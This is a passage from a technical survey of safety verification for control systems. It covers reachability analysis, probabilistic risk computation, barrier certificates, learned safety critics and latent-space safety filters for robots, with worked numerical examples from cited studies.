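Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional problem of avoiding collisions between several vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem of driving through a narrow passage. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10¹⁸ points for the collision problem. The network's memory use depends mainly on how complicated V is.

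A network with a small average error can still be wrong about a particular state. If it overestimates V by 2 metres, a car 24 metres from the wall on a dry road appears to have 1 metre to spare when it is going to crash. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) noted that no method at the time could accurately verify backward reachable tubes for high-dimensional systems. Without such a check, the sign of the network's output does not prove that a state is safe.

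Another way to avoid the grid is to compute forwards from the current state only. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a one-tenth-scale racing car. A program computes every position the car could reach over a short horizon if it carried out the proposed action. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, a simpler safety controller takes over. The method works with any driving software, including neural networks, because it examines only the effects of the action.

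With a one-second horizon, though, the program would let a car 30 metres from the wall continue at 20 metres per second. After that second, the car would be 10 metres from the wall and need 25 metres to stop. The program also predicts other cars' positions using constant speed and direction, so it can miss a collision with a car that swerves.

### Disturbances with no upper limit

Worst-case methods need a limit on the disturbance. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, point out that a particle moving under pure random noise could be anywhere after any length of time, however short. Its worst-case reachable set is the whole space, so it is uninformative.

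One fix is to choose a limit and calculate how often the noise will exceed it. Suppose a controller keeps the system safe as long as a normally distributed disturbance stays within three standard deviations of its mean. The disturbance has a 0.27% chance of exceeding that limit at each step, and a 24% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent steps. The worst-case guarantee therefore shows only that the risk over those steps is at most 24%. A limit of five standard deviations lowers this bound to about 0.006%, but the safe set shrinks because the controller has to withstand larger disturbances.

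Jafarpour and colleagues instead compute a region that contains the system at a given time with high probability, such as 99.9%. They find the set of states that the system could reach without noise, then widen that set to allow for the noise. Let δ be the permitted probability that the system is outside the region. The extra width grew like √(1/δ) in earlier methods, but grows like √(log(1/δ)) in theirs. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies √(1/δ) by 10, but √(log(1/δ)) by only about 1.4.

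Each of these regions applies to a single moment, while risk covers the whole run. If the region for δ = 0.0001 contains no unsafe states at any of 100 steps, the risk over those steps is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

### The highest probability of staying safe

To compute the risk itself, we can use the dynamic programme of Abate and colleagues, which works backwards from the last step. Let S_k(x) be the highest achievable probability of staying in the safe region from step k until the last step, N. Then

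- S_N(x) = 1 if x is in the safe region, and 0 otherwise
- S_k(x) = the maximum, over actions, of the average of S_{k+1}(next state) if x is in the safe region, and 0 otherwise.

The lowest achievable risk from state x is 1 − S_0(x). The computation is fixed-horizon value iteration for continuous states, so the average over next states is an integral weighted by their probability density.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare methods on a system simple enough to check. We can think of it as a vehicle drifting within its lane. At each step, a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres moves it left or right. It starts within 0.25 metres of the centre and must stay within 1 metre for 10 steps. There are no actions to choose, so each step of the calculation only averages the risk over the possible pushes. With one step left, the risk is 50% at the edge, 16% at 0.9 metres from the centre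 and less than one in a million at 0.5 metres. Working back through all ten steps, the probability of staying safe from the worst permitted starting point is 0.9884, a risk of about 0.012.

The calculation generally cannot be done exactly, because each round would require solving a separate problem for each of infinitely many states.

Often the system must also reach a target, and a parked car avoids the wall without ever arriving. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, adapt the programme to this case. They set the value to 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe states, and take the best average everywhere else. They fix no horizon but assume that every run eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state, so the best probability of arriving and the lowest risk add up to 1, as they do for the office agent.

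### Dividing the space into cells

The simplest approximation divides the space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. Schmid and Lygeros do this for a robot that has to reach the corner of a 50-by-50-metre room without hitting a wall. The robot can turn only while standing still, and it then moves 3 metres in a slightly wrong direction. They divide the room into one-metre squares, allow 18 directions, and simulate 1,000 moves for each combination of square and direction, or 45 million in total. The resulting model is finite, so the methods for finite MDPs are sufficient.

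Representing the probabilities as a sum of smooth bumps instead of cells took far longer (5,355 seconds with 20 × 20 bumps, against 90 seconds with 100 × 100 cells) and tended to give more optimistic answers. The cell method was faster mainly because it computed the transition probabilities once and stored them, which is feasible only when the state has few dimensions.

Estimating the risk in each cell from one representative point can give a value that is too low. In the drifting vehicle's lane, one cell runs from 0.8 to 0.9 metres right of centre. The chance of leaving the lane on the right at the next step is 2.3% from the inner edge of the cell, 6.7% from the middle and 15.9% from the outer edge. A model that uses the middle therefore understates the risk for a vehicle near the outer edge.

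Laurenti and Lahijanian show how to get a guaranteed bound by keeping the whole range, here 2.3% to 15.9%. Each cell becomes a state whose transition probabilities are ranges. The worst-case calculation gives an upper bound on the risk at every point in the cell, and the best-case calculation gives a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds shows how precise the answer is.

Smaller cells have narrower ranges. For the cell from 0.88 to 0.90 metres, the chance of leaving on the right is between 11.5% and 15.9%. The upper bound on the risk over ten steps is about 0.25 with 20 cells across the lane and 0.025 with 100 cells. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, as the cells shrink, the bound approaches the lowest achievable risk and the policy computed from the cells approaches the best one.

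They also estimate how many cells are enough for an error of at most ε. In n dimensions the number is roughly

(ℓ × H × L / ε)ⁿ,

where ℓ is the width of the safe region, H is the horizon and L measures how quickly the transition probabilities change as the state changes. In the lane, ℓ = 2, H = 10 and L is about 4. An error of 0.01 would then require about 8,000 cells, or 64 million in a two-dimensional problem with the same constants. They describe the estimate as conservative, and the example supports this, because 100 cells already reduce the error to 0.013. In practice it is better to compute the upper and lower bounds and refine the cells until the two are close enough for the decision. The exponent n remains, however, so this method has the same difficulty with dimensions as Hamilton–Jacobi grids.

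### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate gives an upper bound on the risk without computing it step by step. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- from any safe state, B rises on average by at most c in one step, where c is zero or more.

If these conditions hold, the risk over T steps from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀) + cT. For example, if B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0005, the risk over 100 steps is at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.0005 = 0.06.

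The proof treats B as a kind of budget. After k steps, define

M_k = B(x_k) + c × (T − k),

which is the current value of B plus the largest average rise still allowed. We stop the process if it enters an unsafe state. In each step before that, B rises on average by at most c, while the allowance for future steps falls by exactly c. So M never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Its average when the process stops is therefore at most its starting value, B(x₀) + cT. Every run that enters an unsafe state stops with M at 1 or more, and every other run ends with M at 0 or more. The average of M at the end is therefore at least the probability of entering an unsafe state, so that probability is at most B(x₀) + cT.

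For the drifting vehicle, we can take B(x) = x², where x is the distance from the centre in metres. B is never negative and is at least 1 outside the lane. At each step, a random push with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average of x² by 0.1² = 0.01, so c = 0.01. From 0.25 metres off centre, the risk over ten steps is at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625. This bound is valid and easy to compute, but it is about 14 times the true risk of 0.012.

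Most of the looseness comes from c, which has to cover the largest average rise in B anywhere in the safe region and is added to the bound at every step. The most obvious barrier, where B is 1 outside the lane and 0 inside, fails for this reason. A vehicle at the very edge of the lane has a 50% chance of leaving at the next step, so c is 0.5 and the bound over ten steps is 5. A good barrier rises gradually towards the unsafe states, so that no single step raises it much.

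If B never rises on average, c is 0 and the bound holds for any number of steps. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) studies a system that multiplies its state x at each step by a random number drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 0.5. The state starts at −0.9 and has to stay between −1 and 1. Each step reduces x² to 58% of its previous value on average, so the barrier x² bounds the risk at 0.9² = 0.81. The steeper barrier |x|⁵ also falls on average and gives a bound of 0.59. The exact risk over 50 steps is 0.232, of which 0.194 comes from the first step.

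### Finding a better barrier

Engineers usually let a program search for B. They commonly look for polynomials that are sums of squares, since a sum of squares can't be negative. If the system's equations are also polynomials, finding the barrier with the lowest bound often becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Researchers also train neural networks as barriers, but they have to prove that the network meets the conditions everywhere, not only at the points they sampled.

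The search can give a worse bound than one worked out by hand. Laurenti and Lahijanian report that for the drifting vehicle, a search over polynomials of degree 2 guaranteed only a 0.001 probability of staying safe. But x² has degree 2 and guarantees 0.8375, so the search must have missed it. A poor bound from a barrier program may therefore be due to the search rather than the system.

Chen and colleagues explain barriers as an approximation to the dynamic programme. They prove, working backwards from the last step, that the barrier's bound is at least as large as the exact risk at every stage. They use a more general condition on how B may change, in which the average of B after one step is at most B(x)/α + β. The bound over T steps is then

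B(x₀)/α^T + β × (1 + 1/α + 1/α² + … + 1/α^(T−1)).

With α = 1 and β = c, the bound is again B(x₀) + cT. An α below 1 lets B grow in proportion to its current size, and an α above 1 requires B to shrink before β is added.

Previous methods also restricted how α and β could be combined. Chen and colleagues found that, in unsafe states, this restriction was stricter than the proof required. The final bound only has to be at least 1 there. Any valid upper bound on the risk already meets this condition, because the true risk there is 1.

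The gain depends on how well the user chose α. For the system that multiplies its state, with α = 1.01, the new condition lowers the bound from 0.743 to 0.592. With the best α tried for each method, the bounds are 0.5903 and 0.5891, so the main benefit is that the user can choose α less carefully. In the other example, the drifting vehicle starts within 0.1 metres of the centre and must stay safe for 20 steps. The new condition doesn't improve the bound there, and the best bound is 0.19, while the true risk is about 0.04.

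Barriers can also handle a mixture of chance and an opponent, such as random rain and worst-case demand for water. The condition is harder to check in this case because the average of B has to allow for the opponent's best response to every possible amount of rain. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan show that if B is concave (its graph never curves upwards) and the opponent's options form a convex set that varies suitably with the state, the random input can be replaced by its average. This makes the condition much easier to check, but requiring B to be concave rules out barriers such as x².

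When the policy isn't fixed, the program has to find a barrier and a policy together, which is generally not a convex problem because the average rise in B depends on both. Programs usually alternate between improving the barrier with the policy fixed and improving the policy with the barrier fixed. Unlike the policy computed from ever smaller cells, the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to approach the best one.

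### Choosing a method

For the drifting vehicle, the bounds from Laurenti and Lahijanian, with the hand-made barrier added, are:

| Method | Guaranteed upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 20 cells | 0.249 |
| neural-network barrier | 0.198 |
| barrier x², by hand | 0.163 |
| best polynomial barrier (degree 16) | 0.161 |
| 100 cells | 0.025 |
| true risk | 0.012 |

If the limit is 0.05, only the calculation with 100 cells shows that the vehicle meets it. The barrier bounds are all above the limit, although the true risk is well below it. An assessor who sees a barrier bound above the limit should therefore ask for a tighter calculation before rejecting the system. When the calculation uses few cells, though, a barrier can give a tighter bound with less computation.

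Barriers also become harder to find as the number of dimensions grows, but the difficulty can grow more slowly than it does with cells. A polynomial of degree 16 has 17 coefficients in one variable and 74,613 in six, which is a large optimisation problem but far smaller than a grid of 10¹² cells. Neural barriers avoid the long list of coefficients, but Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the work of proving them valid still grows exponentially with dimension.

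The methods also need different information about the disturbances. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability needs only their limits, while the cell method needs their full probability distribution. A barrier needs only enough information to bound the average of B after one step. For the barrier x², this is the mean and variance of the push, so the bound of 0.1625 holds for any independent pushes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, normally distributed or not. A designer who is unsure of the distribution's shape may therefore prefer a barrier, even though its bound is looser.

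All these calculations assume that the controller knows the current state. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) considers controllers that have only noisy or incomplete measurements. Such a controller usually keeps a belief, a probability for each state the system might be in. For safety, the belief must also include the probability that the system has stayed safe so far. A room that is probably at 20 degrees now may have been too cold an hour ago, and a belief about only the current temperature would omit that.

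Solving the problem exactly soon becomes impossible. The standard method represents the best achievable value with a set of vectors, and each step back in time replaces n vectors with as many as u × n^y, where u is the number of actions and y the number of possible measurements. With two of each, a single vector can become 2, then 8, 128, 32,768 and, after five steps, over 2 billion. Lesser and Oishi therefore keep only one vector for each belief in a sample. Leaving out vectors can only lower the computed probability of staying safe, so any error from this shortcut overstates the risk.

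## Learning the risk of an action from experience

Model checking and reachability analysis need transition probabilities or equations of motion. A robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector usually has neither, only camera images and a log of what it did and what happened next. Engineers can use such a log to train a safety critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the risk of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy.

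### One update by hand

The critic should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the step ends in failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, this is the usual formula for the risk of an action. The factor (1 − c) ends the calculation at the first failure, so each run contributes at most one failure.

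Without a model, nobody can compute the average E, but each step in the log supplies a sample of it. Suppose the critic currently estimates the office agent's risk in Holding as 0.08 for sending and 0.05 for redacting. In the logged step, the agent redacted and returned to Holding without a leak, so c = 0. The agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so the average risk in Holding is 0.065, which is the target for redacting when γ = 1. The critic moves its estimate part of the way to this target, say a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.0515. If the redaction had leaked, the target would have been 1 and the new estimate 0.145. If the agent had finished harmlessly, the target would have been 0 and the new estimate 0.045.

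Over many redactions, these outcomes occur in their true proportions. Once the estimate for sending is close to 0.1, the estimate for redacting settles near the correct value of 0.033, even though redaction's 2% failure rate is not an input to the critic.

A table of estimates is enough for the office agent. When the input is camera images, engineers instead train a neural network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. They compute the target with a copy of the network that changes slowly, because otherwise every adjustment to the network would also change the target.

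### Why the log must contain failures

If the log contains no failures, c is 0 at every step, and a critic that gives every action a risk of 0 fits the data perfectly. Careful agents are more likely to produce such a log. The best office policy leaks on 0.5% of requests, so a log of 200 requests has a 37% chance of containing no leaks. An estimate based on n failures typically has a relative error of about 1/√n. To reduce the error to 10%, the company would need about 100 leaks, which would take about 20,000 requests to collect.

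Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let the agent fail first where failures do little damage. They suggest using a simulator, a slow-moving robot or records of past car accidents. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, cause failures on purpose. They repeatedly steered a surgical robot's arm towards the nearest obstacle, which gave 649 violations in 6,000 recorded steps. For a simulated arm that has to lift one block without toppling others, they added random noise to its movements near the blocks and got 363 violations in 20,000 steps. Recovery RL still worked well on this task with only 1,000 recorded steps, but not with fewer. They point out that a robot's failures on earlier tasks can also be used.

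Selecting logged steps by their outcome biases the critic. If a team keeps all 10 leaks from 100 unredacted emails but only 10 of the 90 harmless ones, the critic learns a risk of 0.5 for sending an unredacted email instead of 0.1. Steering a robot into danger doesn't in itself bias the critic, because the log records the state and the action that led to the failure.

### What discounting does to the number

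Safety critics usually use a discount factor γ below 1, so they underestimate the risk of failures far in the future. With γ = 0.99, the estimated risk of a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

A discounted critic therefore gives the probability of failure in an imaginary run that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, rather than in the actual run. The imaginary run lasts 100 steps on average if γ is 0.99 and about 3 if γ is 0.7. For a robot with a constant 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the true risk over 500 steps is 39%, but a perfect critic would give 9.1% with γ = 0.99 and 0.33% with γ = 0.7.

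Researchers have chosen surprisingly low values of γ. Srinivasan and colleagues mostly use γ = 0.7 and block actions that score above 0.1. An action that is certain to lead to a fall in seven steps scores 0.08 and is allowed, in a task with up to 500 steps per episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues use values of γ between 0.5 and 0.85 and limits between 0.05 and 0.35, which they tuned to get the best ratio of successes to violations. A limit chosen this way controls how readily the system intervenes and does not represent a failure rate that anyone has agreed to tolerate.

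γ was kept low because raising it too far spread high scores across so many states and actions that the critic no longer separated safe ones from unsafe ones. Reporting the critic's score as a probability still requires training with γ = 1. If the horizon is fixed, the state should also include the number of steps left.

### Three methods from 2020

Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 method learned a risk estimate alongside the usual estimate of reward. In 2020, three groups used neural networks to apply the idea to harder control problems.

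Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic while the agent learns an easy task, then use it to filter the agent's actions on a harder one. At each step, the agent draws several candidate actions and discards those whose estimated risk is above the limit. If none remains, it takes the least risky one. In simulation, a four-legged robot that could already run at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and about three times as often without the critic. An agent that had to get past two lava pits fell in on 1% of attempts. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any competing method, but an agent without the filter became better at the task.

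Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's discounted risk stays within the limit, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced. It also assumes that the training data cover everything the agent meets later and that every safe state offers a safe action. The last assumption is that an action's chance of causing a failure at the next step is either zero or above the limit. The office agent doesn't meet this condition when the limit is 0.05, because redacting leaks with probability 0.02. Srinivasan and colleagues use these assumptions only in the proof. In one experiment, they increased the friction under the robot's feet by 25% after the first phase, so the critic had learned from a robot that moved differently.

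When the critic's estimate is too high, Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL switches to a second policy that acts only to reduce it. They scored each method by dividing its successes plus 1 by its violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. More successes can raise this score as well as fewer violations, so it doesn't show how often violations occurred.

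They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, which is more informative about the critic. It was for over 95% of violations in the block-lifting task, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot it never was, so the critic had missed every violation. Detecting danger early is also of little use if the recovery policy is poor. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the recovery policy for a simulated robot called Ant succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time. A version of Recovery RL and two other methods each had 38,000 to 55,000 falls in total.

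The third method deals with optimism about untried actions. A filter that selects the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to select the one whose risk the critic underestimates most. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a risk of 0.05, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 0 on average, so the chosen action looks harmless. The errors are usually largest for actions that rarely appear in the log.

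Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore make the critic overestimate risk on purpose. They add this term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × (average Q over the logged actions − average Q over the actions the current policy would choose).

The term raises the estimates for actions the policy favours and lowers those for actions in the log. If the policy favours an action missing from the log, no recorded outcome limits its estimate, so it rises towards the cap of 1.

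The critic overestimates the average risk over the policy's choices, but not necessarily the risk of each action. If the critic is a table with one entry per action, the entry that minimises the new total is the ordinary target plus α × (p/b − 1), where p is the action's share of the policy's choices and b is its share of the log. Suppose the office log contains equal numbers of sends and redactions from Holding, the current policy sends 40% of the time, and the true risks are 0.10 for sending and 0.032 for redacting. With α = 0.05, the estimate for redacting rises to 0.042, but the estimate for sending falls to 0.09. The average over the policy's choices rises from 0.059 to 0.061, which is slightly cautious, but the critic now underestimates the risk of the more dangerous action.

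Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling. It cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still happened when they set the limit to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

They also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each change of policy:

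χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the limit, ζ the sampling error, Δ the critic's average overestimate and δ the largest permitted change in the policy. ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε, or 14 if ε is only 0.01. The critic would then have to overestimate by 0.14 on average to bring the bound back to the limit, which was 0.03 in their main experiments. This guarantee therefore requires knowing how far the critic overestimates, while the one from Srinivasan and colleagues requires the critic to be exact. Verifying either condition on a real robot would require knowing most of what the critic is meant to estimate.

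### When the policy changes

A critic goes out of date when the policy changes. If the office agent stops tossing a coin and always sends, a critic trained on the old log still estimates the risk of reading the full record as 0.067, although it is now 0.10.

Old data can also make a critic too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that an agent's early policies are often reckless, so a reckless action may follow even a cautious one in the log. They therefore train the critic mainly on recent runs in which the filter was active. In theory, the targets should also assume that the filter will stay active, but early in training the critic rejected nearly everything, so they computed the targets as if the agent would act without a filter.

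The next action a′ in the update can come from the log or from the current policy. If it comes from the log, the critic estimates the risk of the old policy. Drawing it from the current policy makes the critic estimate that policy's risk instead, but the target may depend on an estimate for an action that the agent has never tried.

Continuing to train the critic and the recovery policy during the task doesn't always matter much. On the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method did far worse without training before the task. Its performance dropped much less when they trained the critic and the recovery policy beforehand and then left them unchanged.

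### Learning a margin instead

A network can also learn the safety value function, which gives the smallest margin l the system will have if it acts as well as possible. The undiscounted equation, V = min{l, max V(next)}, is a poor basis for learning because it can have many solutions. For a parked car 5 metres from a wall, it becomes V = min{5, V}, which is true of every V up to 5, so training never corrects a first guess of −3.

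Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version:

V = (1 − γ) × l + γ × min{l, max V(next)}.

With γ = 0.9, the parked car's equation is V = 0.5 + 0.9 × min{5, V}, and its only solution is 5. A first guess of −3 becomes −2.2, then −1.5, and each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error. A contraction is an update that brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) explains that repeating such an update leads to the same solution from any starting guess.

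Discounting also inflates the margin. A car 24 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second on a dry road needs 25 metres to stop, so the true value is −1. With full braking, its margin at one-second intervals is 24, 8, 0 and finally −1. Working backwards from −1 with γ = 0.9 gives −0.9, −0.01 and then +2.4, so a car that is certain to crash appears safe. With γ = 0.99 the result is −0.65, which has the right sign. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

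The direction of the error depends on the equation. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers systems that must reach a target and avoid harm. Its discounted equation is conservative, because for any γ the set of states it labels as good lies inside the true set.

A margin is the better choice when failures are scarce, because every step provides information. If one run stops half a metre from the wall and another stops ten metres away, c is 0 throughout both, but the margins show which was more dangerous. Like other worst-case measures, a margin also suits systems with a real opponent. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the discounted equation that includes an opponent.

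But someone has to supply l, which is difficult for a harm like leaking information by email, because an email has no measurable distance from a leak. A probability is better for such harms, and for systems where chance always leaves some risk. Averaging the margin over chance outcomes can also hide the harm. If a car stops 1 metre short of a wall on 99 runs out of 100, but hits it on the last run because it needed another 50 metres to stop, its average margin is 0.49 metres, which looks safe.

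### Measuring how much evidence the critic has

An estimated risk of 0.05 could come from 1 leak in 20 attempts or from 50 leaks in 1,000. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such cases by counting how often each action has led to each state. From the counts they derive a mean and a variance for the risk, and then apply Cantelli's inequality, by which the chance that the true risk is at least k above its mean is at most

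variance / (variance + k²).

In this example the standard deviations are about 0.048 and 0.007. The chance that the true risk is 0.10 or more is therefore at most 48% after 20 attempts and 2% after 1,000. If the limit is 0.10, a cautious agent could reject the action with 20 attempts and accept the one with 1,000, although their estimated risks are equal.

Counting doesn't work for camera images, since the same image almost never occurs twice. An alternative is to train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a sign of too little data, but running them all takes longer. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses a network that outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, in a single pass. The estimated risk is m, converted to a value between 0 and 1. The variance due to lack of data is β / (ν × (α − 1)), where ν is the amount of evidence. With α = 3 and β = 1, this variance is 0.5 when ν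 is 1 and 0.05 when ν is 10. Training penalises the network for outputting strong evidence when its prediction is far from the target.

A recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over if either the risk or the variance reaches its threshold. For a real robot arm inserting a USB plug, the thresholds were 0.65 for the risk and 0.45 for the variance. An action with an estimated risk of 0.10 would therefore trigger recovery if ν were 1, but not if ν were 10.

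Shithil and Liu trained the arm in three sessions of three hours for each method. An unsafe event was, for example, pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area of the motherboard. The averages were:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 56 | 71% |
| critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, triggered by risk only | 32 | 66% |
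| SEVI, triggered by risk or lack of evidence | 15 | 83% |

The three filtered methods used the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the critic and its triggers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the trigger that responds to a lack of evidence. The gains over the older type of critic were smaller in simulation, with 30% fewer unsafe events when the robot removed a block from a stack and 13% fewer when it fitted a nut onto a peg.

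When the researchers added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI detected only 57% of unsafe runs, though it correctly passed 91% of safe ones. They offer no formal guarantee, and they needed 50 failed runs as well as 50 successful ones to set the thresholds. The variance also can't reflect a change that the robot's sensors don't detect. If somebody fitted a more fragile socket that looked the same, the critic's output would still indicate plenty of evidence for an estimate that no longer applied.

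## Learning the safe and unsafe sets from images and text

For the car, the margin was the distance to the wall. Nobody can write a comparable formula for a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets, because the bag folds unpredictably and the robot has camera images instead of a position and a speed. But a person can tell at once from an image whether there are sweets on the table. People can also recognise abusive replies from a chatbot more easily than they can define abuse. In such cases, engineers can train a classifier on labelled examples and use it to mark the unsafe states.

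A classifier of this kind detects only harm that has already happened. To find states that will lead to harm, engineers also need a model that predicts what happens next, and they have to learn that from recordings too.

### The latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, combine the two in a "latent safety filter". Building one takes three stages:

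- Engineers record a robot at work, including runs that fail, and train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state z. Its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action.
- People label the recorded images as failures or not. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to give safe latent states a positive score and failures a negative one, and this score serves as the margin.
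- A reinforcement learning program practises inside the world model. It tries actions, receives the predicted latent states and their scores, and learns the safety value function from the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. It also learns a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

The spills in the third stage happen only in the model's predictions. When the robot is working, the filter encodes the current image and computes the value of the action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

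Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. One or two sweets sometimes spilled despite the filter. The researchers attribute this mainly to the robot's inability to see where the sweets are inside the bag. They also show a worse failure when the open end of the bag was out of the cameras' view.

### Why a classifier makes a poor margin

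The original filter either leaves an action alone or replaces it completely. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that this can prevent spills and still stop the robot from doing its job. They returned to the Skittles task with an arm whose ordinary policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, and ran each method 20 times from each of three starting positions:

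| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| replaces the action, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| adjusts the action, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| adjusts the action, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The last two filters change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping its value close to the best achievable. For example, if the fallback action has a value of 0.80, they might accept any action with a value of at least 0.69.

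This works only if the value function distinguishes between actions. An ordinary classifier learns to separate failures from everything else, so its output is close to its maximum in nearly every safe state and drops abruptly at a failure. For the car, its score would be almost the same 30 metres from the wall as 1 metre from it. Braking that leaves 5 metres to spare would then have the same value as braking that leaves 5 centimetres, and the filter couldn't use that value to select the safer action.

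Nakamura and colleagues prove that the steepest slope of the value function is at most the steepest slope of the margin multiplied by the larger of

1 and (1 − γ) / (1 − γL),

where L measures how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. A smooth margin therefore guarantees a smooth value function, as long as γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99, L has to be below about 1.01, which rules out systems where small differences grow quickly, such as a vase about to topple.

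A penalty during training smooths the margin. It applies when the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples differs from a chosen value, and it requires no extra labels. In a simulated car, the penalty reduced the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. On the real arm, neither the smooth margin nor the gentler adjustments helped alone, but together they doubled the rate of safe lifts. The value function also had to learn from the ordinary policy's actions. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version trained only on the fallback policy's cautious actions let the arm move erratically and spill in 20% of trials.

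Saturation does have one advantage, which follows from the equation. Suppose the classifier outputs exactly 1 in safe states and −1 in failures, and the world model predicts the correct chance of each next state. Without discounting, the value of a state is then

V = 1 − 2 × (the lowest achievable risk).

A threshold of 0 would therefore allow an action with a 49% risk of a spill, and limiting the risk to 5% would require a threshold of 0.9. A smooth margin is better for choosing between actions, but its value can't be converted into a probability this way.

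### What the world model leaves out

The filter can react only to what the latent state contains. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax reached 72°C. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared and colour cameras, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

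The usual measure of a classifier gave little warning of this. A simple classifier that used the colour images was right 87% of the time, compared with 97% for infrared. But if only one image in ten shows overheated wax, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the uncertainty about the label Y an image X removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y), where I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

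and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared.

Another model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the colour images revealed no more about the temperature than before. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not when to lift it. It intervened earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and at much more variable temperatures.

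In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera would show a spill, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. Half the training runs used an empty bottle, so a model that can't tell a full bottle from an empty one should predict roughly a 50% chance that a pour causes a spill. But the camera-only model predicted a chance below 20% for more than half of the movements that did cause a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, a spill followed such a low prediction only once in 50 trials.

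Kim and colleagues corrected the thresholds using recorded spills, so that both filters let about one spill in eight through. With either filter, the robot then spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials, so it was no less safe without the touch sensor. It was less useful, though, because the camera-only filter allowed 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, while the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60%.

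### When the predictions are wrong

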